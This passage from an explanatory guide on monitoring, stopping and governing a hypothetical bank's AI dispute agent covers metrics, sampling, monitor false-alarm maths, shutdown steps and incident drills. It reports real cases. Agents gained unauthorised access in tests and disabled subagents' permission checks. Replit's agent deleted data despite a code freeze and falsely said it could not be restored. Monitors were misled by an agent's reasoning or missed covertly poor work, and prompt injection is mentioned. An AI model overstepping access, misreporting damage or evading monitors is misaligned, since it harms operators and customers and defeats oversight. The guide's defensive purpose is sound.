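A nightly check for outdated refund rules catches a fault that the hypothetical bank already knows about. To catch faults it doesn't yet know about, the bank needs a routine for monitoring the dispute agent every day, much as it uses the drift report to monitor the scorecard.

The population stability index still has some use here. If disputes over hotel bookings rose from 5% to 20% of the agent's cases, the index would be about 0.23, with all other disputes counted as one group. But the index only measures the mix of incoming cases, and the agent can make mistakes even when that mix has not changed.

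### What to count

For the drafting assistant, the bank can track factual errors, complaints and employees' corrections. Corrections are easy to collect because the log holds both the draft and the letter the employee sent. Software can separate changes to a date or an amount from changes of wording. If the share of drafts in which employees correct a fact rises from its usual 3% to 7% this week, someone should find out why.

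A fall in employees' corrections to the letters is harder to interpret. The letters may have improved, or employees may have stopped reading them. To tell the difference, a second employee can check a random sample of sent letters against the customers' accounts. Waiting for complaints would take weeks and reveal only the mistakes that customers noticed.

The agent produces more events that can be counted. The normal levels in this table are illustrative, and each threshold for a count is about three standard deviations above normal, assuming the count varies only by chance.

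| Metric | Normal day | Alert above | What a rise can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tool calls | 240 | 286 | A system is down, or a data format has changed |
| Repeated calls with the same details | 90 | 118 | The agent is stuck, or is retrying a payment |
| Refused permissions | 6 | 13 | Prompt injection, or a change in access rights |
| Runs with an unusual sequence of steps | 20 | 33 | The agent is skipping a check, or customers have a new kind of dispute |
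| Average cost per run | $0.40 | $0.50 | The agent is going in circles or reading too much |
| Actions that staff reversed | 12 | 22 | The agent is making more wrong decisions |

Some events deserve attention the first time they happen. If the agent tries to open the file of a customer who is not involved in the case, someone should review that run, even if there were few refusals that day.

Whether an agent's behaviour is unusual depends on the task. *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Four Flynn, Google DeepMind's security chief, wants monitoring that compares an agent's behaviour with what is normal for each task in each workflow and detects deviations in real time. Reading three years of transactions may be reasonable in a dispute over a subscription, but would be odd in a dispute over one parcel.

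The metrics are more informative when monitored together. Sure lists monitoring tool records, user feedback and business results separately among the common failures of company AI, because it hides what caused an incident. At the bank, one team might notice that the agent checks fewer delivery records, another might notice two weeks later that more merchants send proof of delivery, and each could dismiss what it noticed.

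Even a good set of metrics can miss a change at the supplier. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that a supplier's model upgrade can shift a trading strategy's results without setting off an alert, because no single component is broken. The bank can check for such changes by running the same 50 stored disputes through a test copy of the agent every night. Since the disputes stay the same, a lasting change in the answers must come from the agent or something it relies on.

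### Setting the thresholds

The head of card disputes should propose the alarm thresholds because they know what a normal day looks like. But they also have to deal with the alarms, which gives them a reason to set the thresholds too high, so the validators should approve them. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests scaling metrics, thresholds and escalation to the risk, as with its other controls. The dispute agent poses more risk than the assistant, so it needs tighter thresholds.

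A threshold is useful only if the bank has decided what happens when the agent crosses it. After one crossing, the owner might have to read ten of the affected runs by the end of the next working day and record what they found. After a second crossing within a week, or a single very large one, the software might hold all new refunds and call the employee on duty.

Each added threshold raises the chance of a false alarm. If the bank tracked ten unrelated metrics and each crossed its threshold by chance on 5% of days, the bank would get at least one false alarm on about 40% of days. The thresholds in the table are stricter, but real counts also vary with weekends, holidays and sales, so the bank should check the thresholds against several months of its own history.

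A badly calibrated threshold can be worse than none. Narayanan and Nagaraj's software monitors drift in an agent's written reasoning by turning it into vectors and measuring how far recent runs lie from a baseline of approved ones. When they set the threshold by the common method of comparing two halves of the baseline, the software flagged about 90% of the healthy agents in the top risk tier. They attribute this to sample size, since small samples differ more by chance than large ones. Once they calibrated the threshold with the same kind of comparison the software makes in live use, it flagged none of the healthy agents and still flagged every agent that had drifted.

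These results come from a simulation, and an agent's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acted. The bank could start with a simpler measure, such as the share of refunds for which the agent opened the delivery record first. Narayanan and Nagaraj's two-stage response to drift is still worth copying, because crossing a threshold once never triggers a step the company cannot reverse.

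### Reading a random sample

Metrics only cover what someone thought to count, but an employee who reads whole runs can notice that the agent is rude to elderly customers or has misunderstood a new kind of parcel locker. Reading all 2,000 daily runs at three minutes each would take 100 hours, so the bank might have an employee read 50 at random, which would take two and a half hours.

| Share of runs with the fault | Bad runs a day | Chance of finding one that day | Average wait |
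|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 92% | 1 day |
| 1% | 20 | 40% | 2.5 days |
| 0.1% | 2 | 5% | 20 days |
| 0.01% | One every five days | 0.5% | 200 days |

Reading 50 sampled runs a day is enough to find common faults quickly, but rare faults can take weeks. If a fault occurs in 0.1% of runs, the chance of finding it on a given day is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%, so the expected wait is about 20 days. There is also about a 5% chance that the bank still has not found it after 60 days. These figures assume that the person reading the sample recognises every bad run.

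The sample covers one run in 40, so on average 40 bad runs happen for each one the employee reads, however rare the fault is. The bank can use this ratio to decide whether sampling is enough. It can absorb the $3,200 cost of 40 wrong $80 refunds, but 40 leaked customer files would be a scandal, so sampling alone is not enough for leaks.

The bank can shorten the wait if it knows where faults are likely. Suppose both of a day's bad runs are among 200 difficult disputes. An employee who reads 50 of those 200 would find at least one bad run about 44% of the time. But the employee would miss any fault in the other 1,800 cases, so a sensible split is 25 from each group.

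A rare event can stay hidden for months, as Anthropic found. In July 2026, the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after an error left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by Rep. Casar's office, the earliest of the incidents then known went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August, Anthropic found another incident, from January. Sampling was probably not the only reason for the delay, because the tests ran in an outside partner's environment.

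Reading randomly chosen runs is still worth the two and a half hours it takes, because no other part of the routine gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agent goes wrong. It can also find bad runs that every automated check has missed.

### Monitors and false alarms

A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads runs and flags those a person should examine. It can read all 2,000 runs every day. But when bad runs are rare, most of its flags are false alarms, as with the AI grader used in testing.

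Suppose 2 of the day's 2,000 runs are bad, and the monitor catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. On an average day, it flags 1.6 bad runs and 40 good ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are real. In general, if b is the share of runs that are bad, c the share of bad runs the monitor catches, and f the share of good runs it wrongly flags:

share of alarms that are real = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

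Raising c to 95% would hardly help, because the 40 false alarms would remain. Cutting f to 0.2% would raise the share of real alarms to 29%.

A second check can have a similar effect. The bank could have a stronger model reread the 42 flagged runs using each customer's file and the refund rules. If the model forwards 90% of the bad runs and 10% of the good ones to the employee, the employee's work changes as follows.

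| Method | Bad runs found a day | Good runs read a day | Share of runs read that are bad | Reading time | Bad runs missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 50 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.1% | 2.5 hours | 1.95 |
| Monitor | 1.6 | 40 | 4% | 2.1 hours | 0.4 |
| Monitor and second check | 1.44 | 4 | 26% | 16 minutes | 0.56 |

The monitor finds over 30 times as many bad runs as the random sample, with slightly less reading, so a 4% hit rate is better than it sounds. But an employee who sees 24 false alarms for every real one may start dismissing them all. Anthropic had this problem with a monitor for flaws in its training tasks. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

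The second check saves the employee almost two hours a day but leads to about five more missed bad runs a month. That is worthwhile if the bad runs are small wrong refunds, but not if they are leaks. The calculation assumes that the second check's mistakes are independent of the monitor's. If both use the same model and the same information, the second check will tend to repeat the monitor's mistakes.

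Anthropic described the same trade-off in an April 2026 risk update. Its main monitor flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it checked, and a second stage then dropped 95% of those flags. When staff added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, the second stage kept four of them. In real use, however, it dropped two incidents the monitor had flagged, in which a model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focused on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. A bank should set its second check to rank runs by harm to customers, whether or not the agent seems to have intended it.

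When events are rarer, there are more flags to review for each real case. After the July disclosures, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which an AI model then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which comprised seven runs, and nothing else as serious. There was less than one serious case per million flagged transcripts, far too few for people to find by reading them.

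The bank's monitor should also compare what the agent writes with records from other systems, because an agent's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught three of the incidents. Those that rely on a model's written reasoning would have missed one, because the reasoning led them to treat the situation as a simulation in which the model was doing no real harm. If the bank's agent notes that a merchant never replied, the monitor can check that against the mail system's records.

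A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran traffic from some outside contractors without the filters that block dangerous biology requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The setting that disabled the filters also stopped their flags from being logged, and the gap covered about 133 million exchanges. A later review of stored transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse.

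The bank can test the monitor by giving it five invented bad runs every day. A working monitor that catches 80% of such runs would miss all five only about once in 3,000 days, so if it flags none of them one day, it is almost certainly broken. Over time, the results also show whether the monitor still catches 80%.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

The bank can let a flagged action go ahead and review it afterwards, or block it until someone has checked it. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) recommends delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions and blocking for especially high-risk ones. Refunds are somewhere in between. The table applies the monitor's 2% false-alarm rate to the agent's 800 daily refunds.

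| Method | Refunds delayed | Staff time a day | What the bank still pays by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review flagged refunds the next day | None | 48 minutes | Every wrong refund, though it may recover some |
| Hold flagged refunds until someone checks them | About 16 | 48 minutes | Wrong refunds that the monitor misses |
| Hold every refund until someone checks it | 800 | 40 hours | Wrong refunds that the employee misses |

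Holding the flagged refunds takes no more staff time than reviewing them later, but it delays payment, almost always to honest customers. If 4% of flagged refunds are wrong, the average refund is $80 and the bank can usually recover half of a wrong payment, holding a flagged refund saves $1.60 on average. That probably justifies a wait of a few hours but not of several days. If a leaked file would cost the bank $5,000, holding a flagged email saves $200 on average, and the bank should accept a much longer delay.

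The agent runs overnight, when no employees are working, so a refund flagged at 2 a.m. waits until morning. The monitor also has to check every refund before the payment is sent, which adds a few seconds. That delay matters little in a card dispute but would matter in a system that approves card payments within milliseconds.

Changes to the bank's own case notes can go ahead, because staff can correct them the next day. This keeps the live monitor's workload small, since only about 1,400 of the agent's 30,000 daily calls send money or an email out of the bank.

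AI companies have been moving from reviewing agents' actions afterwards towards blocking them. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its test environments that stops a suspicious tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Shah and Flynn used lessons from delayed monitoring of coding agents to build a live monitor for Google's Gemini Spark agent, which lets staff respond to problems such as accidental data deletion as they arise. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's plan as a progression that other companies could follow, from studying what agents do, to raising alerts, to limiting or shutting down an agent in real time. This order makes sense for the bank too, because a month of delayed review would show how many harmless refunds a new monitor would have held.

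### How AI laboratories monitor their own agents

AI laboratories use thousands of agents internally, mostly to write code, and have published more about monitoring them than banks have about monitoring theirs. Shah and Flynn use three measures that a bank could also use: coverage (the share of traffic they monitor), recall (the share of misbehaviour they catch), and the time until someone responds.

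Anthropic's coverage varies greatly with the type of traffic. ai.rud.is reports that by August 2026, one monitor read all the reasoning and answers from the most common agent programs. Another, which also read what the agent had been shown, covered 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that appeared to use tools, and 0.02% of everything else. At the 25% rate, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one call in a run with ten consequential calls. People read about 50 of the flagged runs a week.

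Gaps in monitoring coverage left one damaging incident at Anthropic unrecorded. An employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, and it has no monitoring record to confirm its belief that the agent meant to delete only its own. Since July, the company has extended monitoring to most of its other internal agents.

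OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In five months, its system processed tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That is about seven alerts a day, which people can handle, and many of them came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging but weak evidence of its recall, because employees can report only what they notice.

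At Google DeepMind, a prototype monitor has analysed a million coding tasks. Most of the events it flagged came from agents that had misunderstood a request or were too eager to fulfil it, with no hostile intent. A bank can expect mostly the same kinds of problems from its dispute agent. Poor work is harder to detect than a forbidden action, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed work that a model covertly did badly.

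Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. An exception is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the non-profit AI evaluator METR examined internal agents and their monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them very hard to shut down. Companies could leave the exercise without anyone knowing and could redact what they had shared, so the findings may be more favourable than those of a compulsory inspection.

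### When many agents fail together

Agents that share a supplier's model or a tool can all develop the same fault at the same time. Suppose the bank now runs 20 agents on one model, and staff reverse about 4 of each agent's actions a day. Each agent's alarm goes off at 11 reversals in a day. A supplier update then raises the average to 6 per agent.

On any given day, each agent has only about a 4% chance of crossing its threshold. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is better than even, but the bank would then probably look for a fault in that one agent. The combined count, which normally averages 80, shows the change much more clearly. A threshold three standard deviations above that average would be about 107, and with the new average of 120, the total would cross it on almost nine days in ten.

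The bank should therefore use the register to find agents that share a model version, a tool or a data source, and add up their metrics. When one agent's alarm goes off, the software should show whether the other agents' metrics have moved in the same direction. If the courier changes the format of its delivery records, every agent that reads them may start making mistakes, and fixing the agents one at a time would waste days.

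Adding more agents does not spread this risk. If the daily losses of n similar agents each have variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average loss is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Twenty agents reduce the variance to 5% of a single agent's with no correlation, but only to about 34% with a correlation of 0.3, and adding more agents cannot bring it below 30%. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for the average loss on the worst days. They treat a bad update as a shock that hits all the agents at once, and conclude that monitoring cannot remove this minimum risk. A company has to limit its dependence on one model beforehand.

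For the bank, that could mean running some agents on a second supplier's model, although it would then have to test and monitor two models. If the supplier lets customers stay on an older version for a while, a simpler precaution is to move one low-risk agent to the new version first and watch it for a week.

The problem extends beyond a single company. In Aldridge and Krawciw's simulation of two trading agents, crowding into similar trades raised the risk of large simultaneous losses from 39.2% to 79.3%. No firm can watch its competitors' agents, so only the supplier or a regulator could see such a pattern early.

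The bank's monitor can also share the fault. If it runs on the same model as the agents, one update could make the agents worse and the monitor less likely to detect the decline, and the number of alarms might even fall. The five invented bad runs would expose this within days, and running the monitor on another supplier's model would make a shared fault much less likely.

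## Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

If the hypothetical bank loses confidence in its scorecard, it can withdraw the model the same afternoon. Loan officers go back to the previous version or decide by hand. Applicants may wait longer, but withdrawing the scorecard leaves no work half done, because each score was complete as soon as the model produced it.

The dispute agent always has unfinished work. It emails merchants in 600 cases a day, so if they take three days to reply on average, about 1,800 cases are waiting for a reply at any moment. Payments and emails that the agent has already passed to other systems will still go out after it stops. Its credentials remain valid until they expire or someone cancels them.

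Other agents may also depend on the stopped agent's output. Suppose a second agent looks for fraud patterns in settled disputes. When the dispute agent stops, the second agent could wrongly treat the lack of new cases as a lack of fraud. The bank's register needs to list these dependencies so that staff know which other agents to pause.

### Whether staff can take over

Handling 2,000 disputes a day at 15 minutes each takes 500 hours, or 71 employees working seven hours. If the bank has kept only 20 employees, they can settle 560 disputes a day, and the queue grows by 1,440. A dispute filed 24 days into the shutdown would wait about 60 days, which could already be too long under the two-billing-cycle rule. The 30-day limit for acknowledging a dispute is easier to meet because a standard letter is enough.

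Employees also lose skills they don't use. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses Boris Tane's proposal that AI agents respond first when software fails and call a person only when they can't solve the problem. Tane has founded a company on the idea. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that such arrangements leave people with the hardest problems and little practice on the ordinary ones. Hochstein adds that agents may be the most complex software anyone has built, so the person called in may have to work out what the agent did as well as what went wrong.

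The bank could keep its staff in practice by giving them a random 5% of disputes to handle. That is 100 cases a day, or a total of 25 hours of work shared by about four people. They would also notice if their access to the payment system had lapsed.

From 1 January 2027, California law will require businesses in the state to try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A company with only enough staff for a normal day could miss that limit when it switches off its agents.

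### The order of steps

| Step | What the bank does | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspend new tasks | Stops the case system from sending disputes to the agent | Stopping one copy while the platform starts another |
| 2. Revoke credentials | Cancels live credentials and blocks new ones | Forgetting other agents that this one started |
| 3. Secure the logs | Copies the logs, instructions and source documents, and pauses routine deletion | Fixing the fault first and overwriting the evidence |
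| 4. Switch to the fallback | Gives staff the queue, nearest legal deadline first | Paying a refund the agent has already paid |
| 5. Find affected cases | Searches the logs for every run with the same fault | Checking only cases that customers complained about |
| 6. Reverse or compensate | Cancels, recovers or repays | Taking money back from customers who were owed it |
| 7. Notify | Tells regulators, customers and business partners | Waiting until the list of cases is complete |
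| 8. Retest | Runs the affected cases and the usual tests on the repaired agent | Testing only the fault |
| 9. Approve again | Has the original approvers decide on a restart | Letting the team that made the repair restart the agent |

The order of these steps can depend on the fault. If the agent is getting more refunds wrong, the bank can let current runs finish before it revokes anything. The wait is short, since the agent in case 4471 took 23 seconds from start to payment. If the agent is emailing customers' files to outsiders, the bank should revoke its credentials first, even if that leaves some runs half-finished. Staff then need to check the payment system as well as the case record, since the agent may have paid a refund without recording it.

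If credentials last ten minutes, blocking new ones ends the agent's access within ten minutes, even if canceling the old ones fails. Revocation is harder when agents use broad, general-purpose accounts, as they did in the identity-checking system that Guda and colleagues deployed. If several programs share an account, the bank can't cut off one without cutting off the rest. Nobody could match that system's logs of tool calls to individual decisions either, which would make step 5 largely guesswork.

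Someone on every shift should be able to stop the agent without asking permission, because an unnecessary stop delays the bank by only a few hours. Restarting the agent should require approval.

The bank has less control over other people's agents than over its own. The OCC's framework also covers outside agents that use a bank's channels, according to Morrison Foerster. If a customer's agent floods the bank with false disputes, the bank can block it but cannot switch it off.

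### What the bank can undo

An action is reversible if the bank can restore the earlier state, such as by correcting a case note. For some other actions, the bank can only compensate by taking a new action to offset the harm, and a few actions can be neither reversed nor compensated for.

| Dispute agent's action | Can the bank undo it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry in a case | Yes | Restore the old entry from the log |
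| Wrong refund, not yet paid | Yes | Cancel it |
| Wrong refund, already paid | Sometimes | Charge the card again after telling the customer, or accept the loss |
| Valid claim refused | No, but it can compensate | Pay the refund and any interest or fees the refusal caused |
| Refusal letter with a false reason | No, but it can compensate | Send a correction and reopen the case |
| Customer's file sent to a merchant | No | Ask the merchant to delete it, and tell the customer |

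A false reason can harm a customer even when the refusal was right, because the customer may decide not to challenge it. Guda and colleagues describe this problem in consumer credit, where US law requires lenders to state accurately why they refused an applicant. If a prompt injection changes the decision, the lender may already have sent a notice with the wrong reasons, and containing the attack does not correct that notice.

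Reversibility also depends on time and preparation. If the bank holds each refund for two hours before paying, it can cancel about 67 of them when it stops the agent. Refunds are much harder to recover once the money has left. Deleted data can be recovered only if a working backup exists.

### Four incidents

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders. According to SaaStr, the agent could change live data because development and live use shared one database. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands that removed 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records. It acknowledged this when questioned, according to Fortune (2025).

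The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He recovered it manually, and The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback function. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement. During an incident, a company should check an agent's report of the damage against the backups.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had backups. Replit then added the missing safeguard by separating development databases from live ones, and its agent can no longer modify a live database directly. But according to Replit's documentation, publishing an app carries over the agent's structural changes, including deleted tables, from the development database to the live one, so someone still has to read those changes first.

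The cause of the second incident is disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. Unnamed employees said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected.

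Amazon attributes the disruption to a person who misconfigured an access role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the disruption affected one service, a cost-tracking tool, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers inquired about it. It has not explained how its staff noticed the disruption. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. GeekWire reports that the Financial Times article described at least two such outages, but Amazon denies that the second happened.

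In both versions, the missing safeguard was a limit on what the role could do. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have caused the same outage, but an engineer might not have chosen to delete the environment. That possibility matters to a company deciding how much access to give an agent.

A similar argument followed in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Amazon had noted a "trend of incidents" involving AI-assisted changes, among other causes. Amazon replied that only one recent incident on its shopping site had involved AI tools, that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have.

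In July 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The agent had unrestricted permissions. It reported its own mistake, as the title indicates, but the developer's backups were incomplete and restored only part of the data.

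The fourth incident became public in October 2026, when a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, writes that the production company, Mastiff, had reportedly given the agent access to its server. The backup failed, but the raw footage survived, so editors have to cut the whole season again. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

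TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed human error and denied that an agent had acted independently. Landymore observes that her account does not rule out a role for AI. Lindqvist called the failed backup the big problem, and she has a point, since a working backup would have made the deletion a minor nuisance whoever caused it.

Arguing about whether the AI or a person was to blame can distract a company from the conditions it controls. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) makes this criticism of the debate over OpenAI's agents, which gained unauthorised access to systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Singh argues that describing the agents as "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for what made the breach possible.

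### What a delay costs

Suppose a supplier's update makes 5% of the dispute agent's 800 daily refunds wrong. Each wrong refund costs $80, and an employee needs three minutes to recheck a refund.

| Bank finds the fault after | Wrong refunds | Money paid by mistake | Refunds to recheck | Hours of rechecking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40 | $3,200 | 800 | 40 |
| 5 days | 200 | $16,000 | 4,000 | 200 |
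| 20 days | 800 | $64,000 | 16,000 | 800 |

Finding the wrong refunds is most of the work, because the bank has to check 20 refunds for each wrong one. It could have the repaired agent recheck the refunds first. If the agent flags 90% of the wrong refunds and 2% of the correct ones, the 20-day search produces 1,024 flags, which an employee can read in about 51 hours instead of 800. The bank would miss 80 wrong refunds. It should not take money back automatically, because 304 of the flagged refunds, almost 30%, went to customers who were entitled to them.

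Once the bank has found the fault, it has to choose how much of the agent's work to stop. If staff time costs $40 an hour, settling every dispute by hand costs $20,000 a day, far more than the $3,200 in wrong refunds. Having staff check each refund before payment costs $1,600 a day. Checking the refunds after payment would save nothing, because it would take just as long. Returning to the previous model version is cheaper still, if the supplier offers it. The bank should stop the agent completely when it doesn't know which actions are going wrong, or when it can't repair the harm, such as leaked files.

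### Telling regulators and customers

Pape (2026) reports in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that US banks must tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours. The 36 hours start when the bank determines that the incident is serious enough to qualify. The rule also covers failures without an attacker, such as a botched update that cuts off many customers.

Forty wrong refunds would almost certainly fall below that threshold. A fault that stopped the bank from handling card disputes for most of its customers might meet it. One leaked customer file probably wouldn't, but a state data-breach law could require the bank to tell the customer, depending on what the file contained. Contracts can add duties, as Morrison Foerster notes, for example to a card network or a business partner.

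If the bank needs two days to list the affected cases, it will have to notify its regulator before it knows how many there are. The first notice can be short, because the rule requires prompt warning, not a finished investigation. The bank should decide beforehand who judges whether an incident qualifies and who notifies the regulator, since a disagreement during an incident would delay any help the regulator could give.

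If the agent refused a customer's valid claim, the bank should tell the customer that it has reopened the case and when to expect the money. Before charging the card of a customer who received an undeserved refund, the bank should explain why it wants the money back and how to object.

### Retesting and restarting

A rushed repair can cause a second failure. In November 2026, outages hit US banks, airlines and the National Security Agency. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, cites reports that bank executives and the agency blamed hurried updates. AI was finding security flaws so quickly that organisations installed more fixes at once than their systems could handle. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, also traces some of the outages to such fixes.

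The bank should therefore test its repair as it would any other change to the agent. It should also add the disputes that went wrong to the permanent test set, so that a later update can't bring the fault back unnoticed. The agent can then return to live work in stages, as at its first release.

After a five-day shutdown with 20 employees working, 7,200 disputes would be waiting. Once the agent returned to full volume, its $90,000 daily cap would allow it to handle about 2,950 cases a day. With the employees still helping, the backlog would clear in about five days. Someone will probably suggest raising the cap to finish sooner, but that would loosen a limit just when the bank has the least reason to trust the agent.

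### Drills

A company can practise stopping an agent and repairing the damage before it needs to. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, recommend borrowing from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause faults to check that safeguards work in practice. They list having no way to roll back changes as a typical failure of large groups of agents. Of the publicly documented agent failures they classified, 82% involved more than one layer, such as a single agent and the people supervising it. A drill for the dispute agent should therefore include the card department, IT, security and the lawyers.

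The cheapest drill is a discussion around a table. In Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), an AI support agent at a fictional booking company starts editing the records of 19 customers, using a credential that should have expired months earlier. The agent may be broken, a customer may have tricked it, or an outsider may have its key. The players have to act before they know which, and some of the reports they receive are wrong. They can use only the people, tools and plans their own company has today, so the exercise quickly exposes any plan that depends on a tool the company hasn't bought.

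The bank should then stop a test copy of the agent, and finally the live one. Stopping the live agent for an hour on a quiet morning would leave 83 disputes for the 20 employees to handle, which would take each of them about an hour. The table lists what to time, with example targets.

| From | To | Target | What a slow result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | Decision to stop | 15 minutes | Nobody on duty thinks they have the authority |
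| Decision | Agent's last action | 2 minutes | A credential or queue is missing from the plan |
| Decision | First dispute settled by staff | 1 hour | Staff have lost access or practice |
| Decision | Data restored from backup | 4 hours | The backup is incomplete or nobody has tried it |
| Decision | List of affected cases | 8 hours | The logs don't identify cases |
| Decision | First notice ready to send | 12 hours | Nobody knows who decides whether to notify |

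At least one drill should start at 2 a.m. without warning, because the agent runs overnight, when the staff are not at work. If the employee on call takes 40 minutes to answer, the agent issues about 22 refunds and sends about 17 emails to merchants in the meantime. The bank also needs software that automatically holds refunds and emails until the morning if nobody answers.

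## Responsibility, suppliers and audit

Some of the delays a drill can expose come from unclear responsibility rather than software. The hypothetical bank has to name in advance who will make each decision about the dispute agent.

### Who decides what

Banks usually divide such decisions among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The business unit that uses a system manages its risks, an independent risk team challenges that unit, and internal audit checks both. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, suggests that institutions build on this division for AI. It calls for effective challenge from auditors as well as validators.

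| Event | Head of card disputes | Independent risk team | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | Proposes the agent's purpose and limits | Approves, sets conditions or refuses | Checks that no agent went live without approval |
| Higher refund limit | Makes the case for it | Sets the new tier and decides whether to allow it | Checks that the decision came before the change |
| Alarm | Has someone read the affected runs, and stops the agent if necessary | Questions the explanation, and can also stop the agent | Samples old alarms to see whether anyone acted |
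| Restart after a fault | Shows that the repair works | Approves or refuses | Checks the retest results |

Only someone senior to both the risk team and the head of card disputes should be able to overrule a refusal, and they should have to do it in writing. If the head of card disputes could overrule it, the risk team would only be giving advice. But risk teams may refuse too often, because they get the blame when an agent they approved fails and little credit for the money a good agent saves. The bank can limit this by setting a deadline for each decision and requiring written reasons.

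Internal audit should check the validators' work rather than test the agent again. SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve and the other agencies, describes audit's role as judging whether model risk management is rigorous and effective, generally without repeating the validation. If the validators ran 500 test disputes, the auditors check that the runs took place and that someone dealt with the failures. Auditors also should not design the controls, because they would later have to judge their own work.

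### Why validators cannot do this alone

The people who validate the scorecard are the obvious candidates for the independent team. They can judge whether 200 clean test runs are enough and how far to trust an AI grader. But they may not know how credentials work, how a merchant could hide an instruction in a document, or which notices the law requires.

Validators also lack authority over much of what makes an agent dangerous. They can reject a model, but the IT department decides what the agent's account can open, and validators cannot reverse a change they disagree with. The consultancy McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* accordingly treats model risk management as one part of a wider structure that also covers cyber, IT, legal and regulatory risk.

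Validators are also short of time. The number of validations at the European banks McKinsey surveyed rose by more than 10% in a year, and about 80% of the banks expect more models to need validation in the following year.

The bank could have a validator, a security engineer and a compliance lawyer review the dispute agent together, with one of them signing the decision so that one person is clearly responsible for it. One reviewer should also read whole runs to catch problems that separate reviews would miss, such as the leaked file.

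### A central office or existing departments

A central AI office can apply the same standards to every system, while business units know their own work better and can move faster. One large global bank in the Financial Stability Board's case studies found that letting its units develop AI separately had limits, and created a central group that reports to the chief executive. That group sets priorities, speeds up deployment and makes sure that units follow the risk standards. Speeding up deployment conflicts with enforcing those standards, so a bank with such a group still needs an independent team to check the group's work.

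The alternative is to spread the work across existing departments. The opinion piece in American Banker recommends that records management, procurement, legal, audit, risk and compliance each update their rules for agents. ASIFMA, the trade body for financial firms in Asia, wants new governance structures only where they are absolutely necessary. Existing departments have expertise and authority that a new office would take years to build. The security team, for instance, can already cancel a credential. But the six departments may write incompatible forms, and each may assume that another has checked the emails.

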